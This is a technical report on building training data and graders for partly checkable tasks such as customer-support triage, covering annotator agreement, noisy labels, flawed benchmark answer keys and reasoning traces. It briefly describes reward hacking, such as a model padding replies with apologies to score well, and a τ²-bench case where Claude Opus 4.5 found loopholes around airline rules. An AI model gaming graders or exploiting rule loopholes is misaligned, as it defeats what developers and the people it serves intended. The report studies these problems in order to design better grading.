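# Training data and grading for tasks that can only partly be checked, with customer-support triage as the example

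## Which parts of a support ticket can be checked

Customer-support triage means reading a customer's message and deciding what it concerns, how urgent it is, who should deal with it and what to tell the customer. When a language model does triage, the task is partly verifiable, because a program can check only some of the output. For example, a program can compare the model's routing label with the queue that handled the ticket. It takes informed judgment to assess whether a reply was clear, or whether the model should have asked a question first.

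Developers adapt a model to such a task through post-training, the stage after its initial training on a large body of text. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example outputs, such as replies that experienced support staff wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four replies to a ticket score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so training makes the last reply more likely and the first less likely. If all four scores were equal, the model would learn nothing from them because no reply would be above or below the average. "Policy"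 in the method's name means the model being trained. This report calls a company's instructions on what support may say or do "service rules".

A deterministic verifier is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same output, such as one that checks for an exact match with a recorded label. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "states that only one charge has settled", that a person or a model uses to grade an output. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually with a rubric in its instructions. All three kinds of grader can be exploited through reward hacking, in which a model earns more training reward without getting better at what the developers wanted to measure, or while getting worse at it. For example, a support model might open every message with a long apology because apologetic replies happen to score well.

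### One ticket, seven parts

Consider an invented ticket:

> You charged me twice and now I'm locked out. I need this fixed before payroll on Friday.

The account records contain one settled charge, which is money that has moved, and one pending hold, which reserves money on the customer's card without collecting it and will lapse in five days. The account is locked after five failed logins. The service rules forbid promising refunds.

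So the customer is mistaken about the second charge, though the mistake is easy to make from a card statement. The hold will outlast the deadline if the ticket arrives on a weekday, since five days from Monday is already Saturday. The records don't show who typed the five wrong passwords or what "this" refers to. The customer may need to sign in to run payroll, or may need the held money to pay it.

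Triage of this ticket has seven parts. The last row of the table, handoff, means passing the conversation to a human operator.

| Part | For this ticket | How to tell whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Billing, or account access | Recorded answer: the label on the closed ticket |
| Route | Payments team, or login team | Recorded answer: the queue that resolved it |
| Priority | Urgent, given the payroll deadline | Recorded answer, but one that rests on somebody's judgment |
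| Diagnosis | One charge and one hold; a lock from failed logins | Experts usually agree, given the same records |
| Clarifying question | "Do you need to sign in by Friday, or do you need the held money?" | Experts reasonably differ on what to ask, and on whether to ask |
| Reply | Explains the hold, deals with the lock, promises no refund | Experts reasonably differ on wording, order and length |
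| Handoff | Yes, if the agent has no means of lifting the lock | Experts usually agree, once they know what the agent may do |

Some parts of the ticket don't fit neatly into one category. Experts would write different replies but agree that the reply must not promise a refund, so that part of it is close to checkable. The billing half of the diagnosis follows from the records, but experts could disagree about the account lock, because one who suspects that a stranger made the login attempts will interpret it differently from one who assumes a forgotten password. The third column is a guess until somebody measures how much experts agree.

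### Do independent experts converge?

*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to a service that trains a model on scores from a customer-defined grader, recommends that developers check before training whether qualified experts, working independently, arrive at the same answers. If they do not, the task may be too ambiguous and may need revision. The experts should have access "only to the same instructions and information as the model". In the invented ticket, an operator who can open the login history might see that all five attempts came from the customer's own laptop. Two such operators would agree on a diagnosis that the model could not reach without that history.

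When experts disagree, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task into clearer parts until they agree. The split into seven parts is an example of the last approach. Experts will mostly agree on whether a reply promises a refund, even when they disagree about whether the ticket was handled well.

Taken strictly, the test would rule out training on replies, since no two experts write the same one. That seems too strict, and OpenAI's own guide lists style among the objectives its method can serve. In the guide's worked example, a model answers a security questionnaire with a fixed label and a short explanation. An exact-match grader checks the label, and another model scores the explanation. For open-ended parts, the sensible version of the test is to have experts grade the same set of outputs and see whether their grades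 converge. Two experts can write quite different replies to the payroll customer and still rank five candidate replies in the same order.

The test will still apply after OpenAI finishes winding down the fine-tuning platform it came with. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, a further restriction on inactive customers followed on July 2, and no customer will be able to start a new job from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

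### Counting agreement without counting luck

When a label is rare, the share of tickets that two people label the same way greatly overstates their convergence, because they would agree on most tickets by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 10% of tickets urgent and agree on 85% of all tickets. If each had assigned the urgent label at random at that rate, they would both say "urgent" on 1% of tickets (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "not urgent" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by chance.

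Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement, so 0.17 is poor. Each annotator marks 20 of the 200 tickets urgent, but they agree on only 5 urgent tickets. The other 165 matches are tickets that both marked not urgent.

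Published studies have found gaps this large between raw agreement and kappa. In *SimInter* (2026), a paper on simulating the users of recommender systems, two annotators judging whether evidence supported a claim agreed 93.3% of the time, but their kappa was 0.20. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), raw agreement on whether a bug report contained a summary was 96.6%, but kappa was close to zero because nearly every report contains one.

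The second case also shows that a low kappa need not mean the annotators are careless. When almost every item has the same label, a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low, and the sample then offers little evidence either way. The remedy is to have the annotators label more of the rare cases, here tickets that at least one person might call urgent, and to report the raw counts beside kappa.

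A single kappa for "triage quality" would hide which parts of triage graders agree on. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed only modestly on some dimensions of quality, and it recommends interpreting agreement between an LLM judge and humans separately for each dimension. For the payroll ticket, that means separate figures for priority, diagnosis, handoff and the other parts. Priority is the part most likely to prove less checkable than it looks. A program can match the database field exactly, but if two good agents would have filled it in differently, an exact match rewards the model for guessing which agent handled the ticket. Exact matching is also easy to satisfy when a label is rare. If 10% of tickets are urgent, a model that never labels a ticket "urgent" is right 90% of the time, which is why OpenAI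 advises balancing such datasets or giving rare labels extra weight.

### When the exact check is wrong

Even when experts largely agree, the program may not check what they agreed on. The payroll ticket belongs under both billing and account access, but if the record has room for only one category, the program will mark a model wrong for choosing the other. Searching replies for the word "refund" is also an unreliable way to enforce a ban on refund promises. The search would flag "this is a hold, so no refund is necessary", which is accurate, and miss "you'll have your money back by Friday", which the service rules forbid.

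The best-documented errors come from public benchmarks for support agents. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, built simulated shops and airlines. A language model plays the customer, the agent under test talks to it and calls tools that read or change a database, and a program grades the result when the conversation ends. The final database must be identical to the one outcome that the annotators recorded, and the agent's messages must contain the required strings. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one option is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more, and wants to know both savings. To pass, the agent must register exactly one return, with the right item and payment card, and its messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". The program doesn't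 grade tone, so a curt reply passes if it contains both numbers, and a reply that rounds them fails even if it is kind.

The design lets the agent converse freely, and the verdict does not depend on anyone's taste. It is also cheap enough to run repeatedly, which allowed Yao and colleagues to measure consistency. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight of eight attempts was about 25%. They acknowledged that an agent may pass without handling the task correctly, for example by issuing a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the shop's rules require.

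*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. It lists five possible checks: the final database, assertions about the state of the world ("service is connected"), information the agent had to convey, actions it had to take, and plain-language assertions about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause. The plain-language assertions come closest to the diagnosis row in the table above, but the telecom tasks use only assertions about the state of the world. An agent that finds the right switch by luck therefore scores the same as one that worked out the fault.

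Failing scores can mislead as well as passing ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a τ²-bench airline task in which a distressed customer wanted to move a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules bar changes to such tickets, and the recorded answer was to refuse. But the rules also let any passenger change cabin, and let passengers in other cabins change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the cabin first and then moving the flights, at extra cost to the customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but Anthropic presented it as legitimate and insightful problem-solving.

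Anthropic was more guarded in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanied the release. The card calls the same behavior a loophole and describes a second one, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted. It says such a path follows the letter of the rules but reaches an outcome they were meant to prevent. Both descriptions are defensible, so the exact check can't settle the matter. Yao and colleagues even illustrate τ-bench with an example where cancelling and rebooking is the solution, for a basic economy ticket bought less than 24 hours earlier. When Anthropic rewrote the rules to say that no route to a modification was acceptable, the model stopped looking for one. The fault was at least partly in the rules, and no grader could have fixed that.

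Other errors in the airline tasks are indisputable. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original airline and retail tasks by hand at Amazon. One answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate that the airline's rules did not allow. Another accepted only one order of steps, although the rules allowed several. Of the 50 airline instructions, 31 were under-specified. For example, a customer with two credit cards would ask to pay with "the credit card", but only one of the cards was accepted as correct. They estimate that such faults capped airline scores at roughly 70%. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the same set reports 24 tasks with known issues.

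A ceiling like that can distort comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63%. On a version that Anthropic corrected, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8%, ten points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 at 77.4%, and Opus 4.1 roughly matched Sonnet at 77.9%. Anthropic had an interest in the corrections, but Sierra later included fixes from both Amazon's audit and Anthropic's submissions in *𝜏³-Bench*. The same errors would do more damage in training than in a benchmark comparison, because a model rewarded against the faulty answer key would learn to give out the certificate.

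Even a flawless answer key would leave most of the payroll ticket ungraded. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, argue from experience at ByteDance that benchmarks of this kind give too much weight to verifiable task success and don't measure enough of the subjective quality of service. Their point applies especially to agents that change nothing in a database, because there is no final state to compare.

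*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, which was trained to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, where customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It was tested on live customers and then deployed. The agent has seven read-only tools. Five retrieve customer data: the customer's referral applications, the details of an application, the offers available to the customer, the terms of an offer, and applications that failed to link to the invited friend. The other two search and open documents in a knowledge base of programme rules. The agent can then answer, ask the customer a clarifying question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or exit, which returns the conversation to general routing. It should hand over when the request needs authority it lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when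 a dispute stays unresolved. It exits when the customer has changed the subject or sent nothing usable. A program can identify which of these four outcomes the agent chose, but deciding whether the choice was right, and whether the accompanying text was true and useful, requires judgment.

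## Turning past tickets into labels and reference answers

A company that wants to train a triage model usually has years of closed tickets, each with a category, a team, a priority and the reply staff sent. Developers can use the fields as labels for exact checks and the replies as reference answers, but neither is safe to use as it stands, because staff fill in the fields to get a ticket through a queue and write replies using information that the model may never see.

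### Sampling, masking and splitting

The work starts with a random sample of the tickets that the model is meant to take over. Stoianov and colleagues randomly drew the 500 conversations in their offline test from those that the bank's old bot had failed to automate and an operator had handled. Some past tickets may be too old to use. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026), a study of Purdue University's research computing help desk, left out 19,714 tickets from an older system because many concerned hardware and documentation that no longer exist.

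Each ticket also needs the customer's records as they stood when the customer wrote. A week after the payroll ticket, the hold has lapsed and somebody has probably unlocked the account. A developer who pulls the current records will find one charge, no hold and no lock, so the correct diagnosis will look made up. Stoianov and colleagues avoided this by saving an export of the customer's records from the time of each chat. The saved conversation has to end at the same point as the records, because later messages often reveal the answer.

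The next step is to mask personal data, which usually takes more than one pass. At Purdue, the first pass replaced email addresses and known names with placeholders. A second pass caught another 4,557 values, 3,773 of them usernames, which a fine-tuned model could have learned and repeated. Barezi and colleagues warn that some names may remain, which is one reason they have not released the data or the model.

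Placeholders keep a sentence grammatical but can erase the connections between facts. If a customer and the friend she invited both become "name", nobody can tell whose bonus is late. Stoianov and colleagues used invented details instead, which kept the data consistent. Dates also need to stay consistent. In the payroll ticket, a developer could move every date by the same whole number of weeks, so that Friday stays a Friday and the hold still ends after it.

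Near-duplicates are common because one fault can prompt many customers to write. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.7% of the escalated tickets in its labeled data from ByteDance's cloud platform repeated an already escalated issue. If one copy lands in the training data and another in the test, the model can do well on the test by memorizing the training copy. Barezi and colleagues compared questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and removed any test question whose similarity to a training question was 0.92 or higher. Removing such pairs across the split is safer than merging them within the training data, because two tickets that open with "you charged me twice" may read almost identically although one customer has a pending hold and the other paid twice.

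The train-test split should separate tickets by date and customer. A deployed model will receive tickets written after its training data ends, and a customer who writes repeatedly brings the same account history each time. Liu and colleagues trained on tickets from August to October 2024 and tested on those from November and December. Stoianov and colleagues held out a second set of 500 conversations, logged two weeks after the first, and excluded every customer who appeared in the training data or the original test. The Purdue split keeps all the material from one ticket together, but it is weaker because it assigns tickets without regard to date or user.

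### How wrong are the recorded labels?

Before anyone relies on a recorded field, experts should relabel a sample of tickets without seeing the recorded value. A few hundred tickets are enough to roughly estimate the field's error rate. With 300 tickets and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) report in *AskALCF* that the "complete" flag on support tickets at the Argonne supercomputing facility does not reliably show that anyone solved the problem. Their system therefore triages every ticket again from its content. A developer who treated every "complete" ticket as a good example could train a model on unsolved tickets.

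Routing labels have a different problem. The team that closed a ticket may not be the team that should have received it first. Suppose the payments team explains the hold to the payroll customer and passes the ticket to the login team, which lifts the lock and closes it. The record then shows "login team", just as it would if the payments team had received the ticket by mistake.

Measured transfer rates vary widely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers reassigned 14.3% of the incidents detected by people, while 90.7% of those detected by monitoring software reached the right team first. *Neural Knowledge Extraction From Cloud Service Incidents* (2020) cites an earlier finding of reassignment rates as high as 91.58% for online services at Microsoft. These figures cover engineering incidents, not customer tickets, and some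 transfers reflect shared work rather than error. Still, given this variation, a company should check its own transfer logs before treating the last team assigned to a ticket as the correct label.

Many developers treat the team recorded on a past ticket as the correct one. In *TeleDoCTR*, Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu (2026) did this when they trained a routing model for telecom faults on 299,495 pairs of tickets and teams. A high score on such data means the model predicts the company's past assignments well, including the mistaken ones. If the transfer history survives, the first team that did necessary work on the ticket is a better label.

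Priority fields often reflect the habits of the staff who fill them in. *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (Lê and Ait Bachir, 2025) uses about 26,000 real tickets whose priority depends on two recorded fields, urgency and impact. The impact field has the same value in 94.7% of them, which could be accurate or could mean that staff leave a default in place. The model's inputs included the time between a ticket's submission and its resolution deadline. If the service desk sets that deadline from the priority, as many do, the model could partly infer the priority from the deadline. Developers should remove from the model's inputs any field that staff fill in during or after triage.

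Label errors also tend to occur between similar categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, found about 10.5% of labels wrong overall but 31% in the "letter" category. Of the letters the auditors relabeled, 84% were really memos. In support tickets, "billing dispute" and "refund request" might be confused in the same way.

Consistent confusion between similar categories does more damage than random errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates the effect on a model that chooses among fixed options. Random errors in 3.5% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, while confusion between similar options at the same rate lowered it by about 1.3. Random errors largely cancel out, but consistent ones teach the model the wrong boundary between categories. Relabeling should therefore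 start with the pairs of categories that staff confuse.

### What to do when the relabelers disagree

When two labelers disagree, the remedy depends on why. If one overlooked a fact, a third person should decide from the evidence. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a dataset of the permissions that AI agents need for office tasks. A human and a language model disagreed about at least one permission in 20 of 60 records. The developers settled each disagreement, giving a one-sentence reason, and found the model right about as often as the human, so accepting the human labels without review would have left many errors in the dataset.

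The same project had a field for how sensitive a task's data was, and the human and the model agreed on it only 60% of the time. The developers concluded that the boundaries between levels were ambiguous and kept the field only as a description. A company might well do the same with priority and stop scoring the model on it.

Sometimes experts have the same facts and still differ, and a ruling would merely record the adjudicator's taste. Developers can then keep the votes. If three of five experts call the payroll ticket urgent, supervised fine-tuning on all five labels teaches the model to give "urgent" a probability of 60%. A reward works differently. Suppose "urgent" earns 0.6 and "not urgent" earns 0.4. A model that answers "urgent" with probability $q$ earns on average

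$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model toward always giving the majority answer, although less strongly than an exact check that pays 1 or 0.

Dropping a disputed ticket is reasonable when nobody can recover the information needed to settle the dispute. Doing so routinely overstates the model's accuracy, because disputed tickets are usually the hard ones. If a model is right on 76 of 80 undisputed tickets and 10 of 20 disputed ones, its accuracy is 86%, but a test without the disputed tickets would put it at 95%.

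Labels that labelers agree on also need some checking. For *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product attributes from online shops, an expert reviewed 400 labels on which the automatic labelers had agreed and overturned 12. People can also agree on an error that their tools created. When Stoianov and colleagues had support staff mark faulty answers, the annotation screen garbled some currency symbols, so staff flagged 139 of 1,025 answers for errors the agent had not made.

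### Votes and clicks as labels

Relabeling is expensive, so some companies collect labels from staff as they work. In *TickIt*, a language model reads support conversations on ByteDance's platform and decides after each new exchange whether to alert an analyst, for instance about a system failure or an angry customer. The alert has an upvote button, a downvote button and a link to the conversation. A vote is a direct label. If the analyst doesn't vote but follows the link and joins the conversation, the system treats that as an indirect sign that the alert was justified. This sign is weaker because an analyst may have to open the conversation to find out that the alert was wrong.

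Between August and December 2024, the system processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Analysts voted on 472 of those, and about 81% of the votes were favorable. Liu and colleagues trained on 312 of the voted tickets and 148 that staff had labeled before launch, then tested on the other 160 voted tickets. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of escalations that were right) with recall (the share of warranted escalations that the model made). Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.819 to 0.862, almost entirely by raising recall from 0.821 to 0.912. The original model reached an F1 of 0.849 without any training when it was shown similar past tickets.

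These figures are less impressive than they look, because votes exist only for tickets that the system escalated. If 81% of the test tickets deserved escalation, a rule that escalated every ticket would have a precision of 0.81, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.90, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's. The votes also can't show what the system missed. If only 2% of the 18,054 tickets it left alone needed a specialist, it would have missed about 360 cases, compared with roughly 1,630 correct escalations. Analysts could fix this with little extra work by also voting on a small random sample of the tickets that the system did not escalate.

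### Training on old replies or looking them up

For free-text replies, developers can either fine-tune a model on past replies or leave it unchanged and have it retrieve similar past tickets each time a customer writes. Barezi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same Purdue tickets.

They first had a language model extract a question and a resolution from each thread. Many resolutions described something a staff member had done, such as raising a storage quota, and a model trained on them would claim to have done the same. So they had the language model rewrite these as instructions for requesting the change. They then removed 632 answers that still claimed an action or reported a temporary state, such as an outage. This left 11,244 training pairs and 400 test questions. The retrieval system found the five most similar training tickets and passed them to a general-purpose model.

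| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned on tickets | Retrieval over tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference answer (BERTScore) | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Correctness, 1–5, judged by Gemma | 2.40 | 3.19 | 2.58 |
| Correctness, 1–5, judged by Qwen | 3.34 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Completeness, 1–5, mean of both judges | 3.07 | 2.85 | 3.11 |
| Average length in words | 255 | 76 | 184 |

Fine-tuning clearly brought the answers closer to the reference answers, but part of that lead came from using rewritten staff replies of the same kind for both training and reference. It is unclear whether the answers also became more correct, because the judges' scores differed. Gemma scored the fine-tuned model far ahead, while Qwen's scores showed no clear difference between it and retrieval and slightly favored the original model. There were no human ratings to check these scores against. Retrieval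 also lets staff add yesterday's tickets to the index without retraining anything, a practical advantage that a test on a fixed set of tickets cannot measure. For a help desk whose systems change often, that may matter more than the differences in the table.

### Correct replies that the model should not copy

The Purdue team rewrote replies because staff could do things that the assistant could not. A less visible problem is that staff may rely on information the model doesn't have. Suppose the operator who handled the payroll ticket opened the login history and wrote, "All five attempts came from your own laptop, so there's no sign of an intruder." The reply is true and reassuring. But a model trained on it without access to the login history can learn only to give this reply to customers with locked accounts, and it will eventually give it to someone whose account a stranger was trying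 to break into.

Stoianov and colleagues measured how often this happens in the bank's referral support. They built a checking agent called Walker, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Walker splits an operator's reply into factual claims and questions. It searches the knowledge base and the recorded tool results for evidence on each claim, and checks whether the context justifies each question. It marks every item as supported, partially supported or not found, and notes where the evidence is.

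Walker found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims. Only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had no unresolved claim or question, since a reply contains about three claims on average and a gap in just one is often enough to spoil it. The roughly 2,190 claims without full support fell into three groups, each with a different remedy.

| What was missing | Claims | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
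| Customer data | About 1,130 | The deadline for a particular customer's reward | Developers extend the agent's tools |
| General product knowledge | About 580 | A status update can take up to 96 hours | Editors add the fact to the knowledge base |
| Service rules | About 480 | Whether support can reconsider a decision | Developers clarify the agent's instructions |

In a test on 100 examples, Walker detected gaps with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.90. About a third of its alarms were false, often because Walker had missed existing evidence, and it overlooked one real gap in ten. If those rates hold for the full set, about 1,450 of the 2,190 flagged claims were real gaps and Walker missed about 160 more. The true share of unsupported claims would then be nearer 19% than 25%, and only 2% or 3% of the claims that Walker approved would lack support. Stoianov and colleagues chose this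 balance deliberately, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an editor's time, while a missed gap can end up in the training data as a verified fact.

An editor reviewed each group of gaps before the team changed anything, because the operator might have been wrong. Manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the inspected examples. After each round of changes, the team ran Walker again on fresh conversations, stopping when it learned nothing more from new runs. It did not aim for 100% support, because the agent will never have access to some records.

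### Why removing the unsupported claims failed

Stoianov and colleagues found that training a model on operator replies with the unsupported claims removed worked less well than training it on filtered teacher trajectories, which are complete records of a stronger model handling the conversations with the agent's own tools. For the first method, a language model rewrote each reply in the operator's style, using only claims that the evidence supported. The model fine-tuned on these rewrites gave responses that matched what the customer needed in 55.2% of cases, while the same base model reached 80.4% after training on the filtered trajectories.

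The rewritten replies were accurate but often no longer answered the question. For example, an operator might have told the payroll customer that the second item was a hold, that the failed logins had come from her own laptop, and that the account was now unlocked in time for Friday. The agent can't see the login history or unlock accounts, so the rewrite keeps only the first statement. The customer learns that the hold will lapse in five days, which is true but doesn't help her run payroll. With the unsupported parts removed, the right response may be to ask a question or hand the conversation over, but a procedure that edits an answer always produces another answer. The developers checked whether each claim had support, but not whether the rewritten reply was still useful.

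The model trained on rewritten replies was not reliably truthful either. A judge flagged 23.7% of its text answers for unsupported or distorted claims or broken service rules, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on filtered trajectories. One likely reason is that a check like Walker's covers the entire knowledge base, while the agent sees only the passages it looks up. A rewritten reply can contain a fact from the knowledge base that the agent never retrieved in that example, which again teaches the model to state things it has not checked.

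The two training sets differed in more than the wording of the replies, so rewriting may not account for the whole gap. Filtering the trajectories explains much of the difference in flagged answers, since models trained on unfiltered trajectories had flag rates between 19.5% and 27.4%. Filtering does not explain the difference in meeting customers' needs, because even a model trained on half of the unfiltered trajectories met them in 73.7% of cases.

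Rewriting seems to have gone better at Purdue, though Barezi and colleagues did not train a model on the original replies for comparison. Their method replaced statements such as "I've raised your quota" with an explanation of how to request a higher one. This works when general instructions can solve the problem. At the bank, the missing information was often a fact about one customer, which rewording could not supply.

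The operator replies were still useful as partial references. For the payroll ticket, the reference would list the settled charge, the pending hold and the failed logins, but leave out where the logins came from. A grader can check whether a new answer conveys those facts without requiring the operator's wording or access. Stoianov and colleagues used verified claims this way for reinforcement learning, but took their supervised fine-tuning examples from the stronger model.

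## Writing diagnostic reasoning traces

A closed ticket shows what staff decided but rarely how they reached the decision. A model trained only on tickets and labels has to infer the method from the results. Developers can supply the method by adding a diagnostic reasoning trace to each training example. The trace is a written account of the steps from the ticket's symptoms and records to a diagnosis and a decision.

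Some companies already have something close to this in their archives. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu trained their telecom model on fault analyses with three parts: how the experts debugged the problem, a root cause chosen from a fixed list, and possible solutions. A support trace needs finer steps. Customers can be wrong about their own accounts, so the trace has to separate what the customer reports from what the records show. It should also name the causes that the evidence ruled out and any doubt that remains. If the payroll ticket arrived on a Tuesday, a good trace might contain the following:

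| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | The customer reports two charges and a lockout, with payroll due on Friday |
| Evidence looked up | One settled charge; one pending hold that lapses on Sunday; a lock after five failed logins; a rule against promising refunds |
| Candidate causes | Second item: a duplicate charge or a hold. Lock: a forgotten password or somebody else's attempts |
| What ruled each out | The second item is still pending, so it is not a duplicate charge. Nothing in the records decides between the two explanations of the lock |
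| Decision | Login team, urgent. Explain the hold, promise no refund, and leave the lock to a person who can verify the customer's identity |
| Remaining doubt | Who typed the passwords, and whether the customer also needs the held money by Friday |

A bad trace can reach the same label:

> The customer is locked out and has a payroll deadline. Lockouts are account access problems, and a deadline makes them urgent. The login team handles account access, so this goes to the login team as urgent.

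Each sentence in the bad trace is plausible, but whoever wrote it never opened the records and ignored half of the complaint. One way to tell the two traces apart is to change a record and check whether the trace would have to change too. If the second item had been a settled charge, the good trace would have to conclude that the customer may really have paid twice and that the payments team should look at it, while the bad trace would stay the same.

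The last row of the table is easy to leave out because tickets have no field for recording doubt. But if every training trace ends confidently, the model has no examples from which to learn when to ask the customer a question or hand over the conversation.

### Where traces come from

Experts can write traces themselves, but this is slow, and they tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them. Their traces may also be worse training data than a model's. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model could beat fine-tuning on human-written ones, even when the model's traces ended in wrong answers. It suggests this is because model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write itself, and because a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. Those experiments used reasoning problems rather than support tickets, where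 experts may know things the stronger model doesn't. Even so, experts probably contribute more by checking traces than by writing them.

A cheaper source of traces is a teacher, a stronger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to reproduce. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which a model generates several traces for each problem and developers keep only those whose final answers match the known one. This suits mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom gives the right number, but a triage label is much easier to guess. Suppose a teacher works out the right queue for 60% of tickets and guesses at random among four queues for the rest. It will guess correctly on another 10% of all tickets, so one in seven of the traces that pass the check (10 out of 70) will contain a made-up justification for a lucky guess.

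Rejection sampling also loses the hardest tickets, because it discards every sample when the teacher gets them all wrong. For those tickets, developers can show a model the right label and ask it to explain why that label is right. Liu and colleagues did this for ByteDance's ticket escalation system. When staff had corrected the model's decision, the researchers gave the model the correct category and had it write the reasoning three times per ticket for variety.

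Most of the rise in F1 from fine-tuning came with these explanations. Training on labels alone gave 0.821, training on the model's own reasoning for tickets it had classified correctly gave 0.831, and adding the explanations gave 0.862. Most of that last gain was in recall, which rose from 0.851 to 0.912. If about 81% of the 160 test tickets deserved escalation, the model caught roughly eight more of them. Part of the gain probably came from the extra training tickets, since F1 also rose to 0.843 when Liu and colleagues added the corrected tickets with the model's original flawed reasoning marked as wrong.

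### Reasons that a solver could not have found

An explanation written with knowledge of the label can contain a justification that nobody could have reached without that knowledge. Suppose the operator who handled the payroll ticket saw foreign logins in the login history and sent the ticket to the fraud team. A model given the ticket, the account records and the label "fraud team", but not the login history, will probably write that five failed logins point to an intruder. The records fit a forgotten password just as well, so a solver without the label would have no reason to favor the intruder explanation. A student model trained on many such traces would learn to treat locked accounts as fraud and to express that conclusion with confidence.

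*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model to reason backward from a conclusion, which is this fault. They put the correct answer in each training prompt, along with a request for "plausible reasoning".

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers a trace. One of their measures compares a model's uncertainty about each next token (a word or part of a word) with and without the answer in view:

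$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{[:t]})) - H(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{[:t]}))\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the trace, $R_{[:t]}$ the trace so far, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the fraud example, a model given only the records might assign equal probability to "intruder" and "forgotten password", which is an entropy of one bit. If it were also given the label, it would be almost certain and its entropy would be close to zero, so this one choice adds nearly one bit to the sum.

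Peng and colleagues tried telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, but this backfired. The traces shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the measure above rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their normalized scale. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The score fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an outline of steps without any values, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in.

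They then trained models on 100,000 questions with each kind of trace. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 70.0% of the problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It solved 33.3% after training on ordinary explanations of known answers and 44.2% after training with the best version of the outline method. Visible answers can't account for the whole fall from 70.0%, because the training questions included little comparable mathematics and every version of the training lowered the score. The roughly 11-point gap between the two kinds of trace is a fairer estimate of the harm.

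A smaller experiment compared these explanations with forward sampling, in which the teacher never sees the answer. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, ordinary explanations led to a score of 44.0, below the 46.7 from forward sampling with the best of three attempts kept for each question. The best outline version reached 55.1, so explaining known answers can still work.

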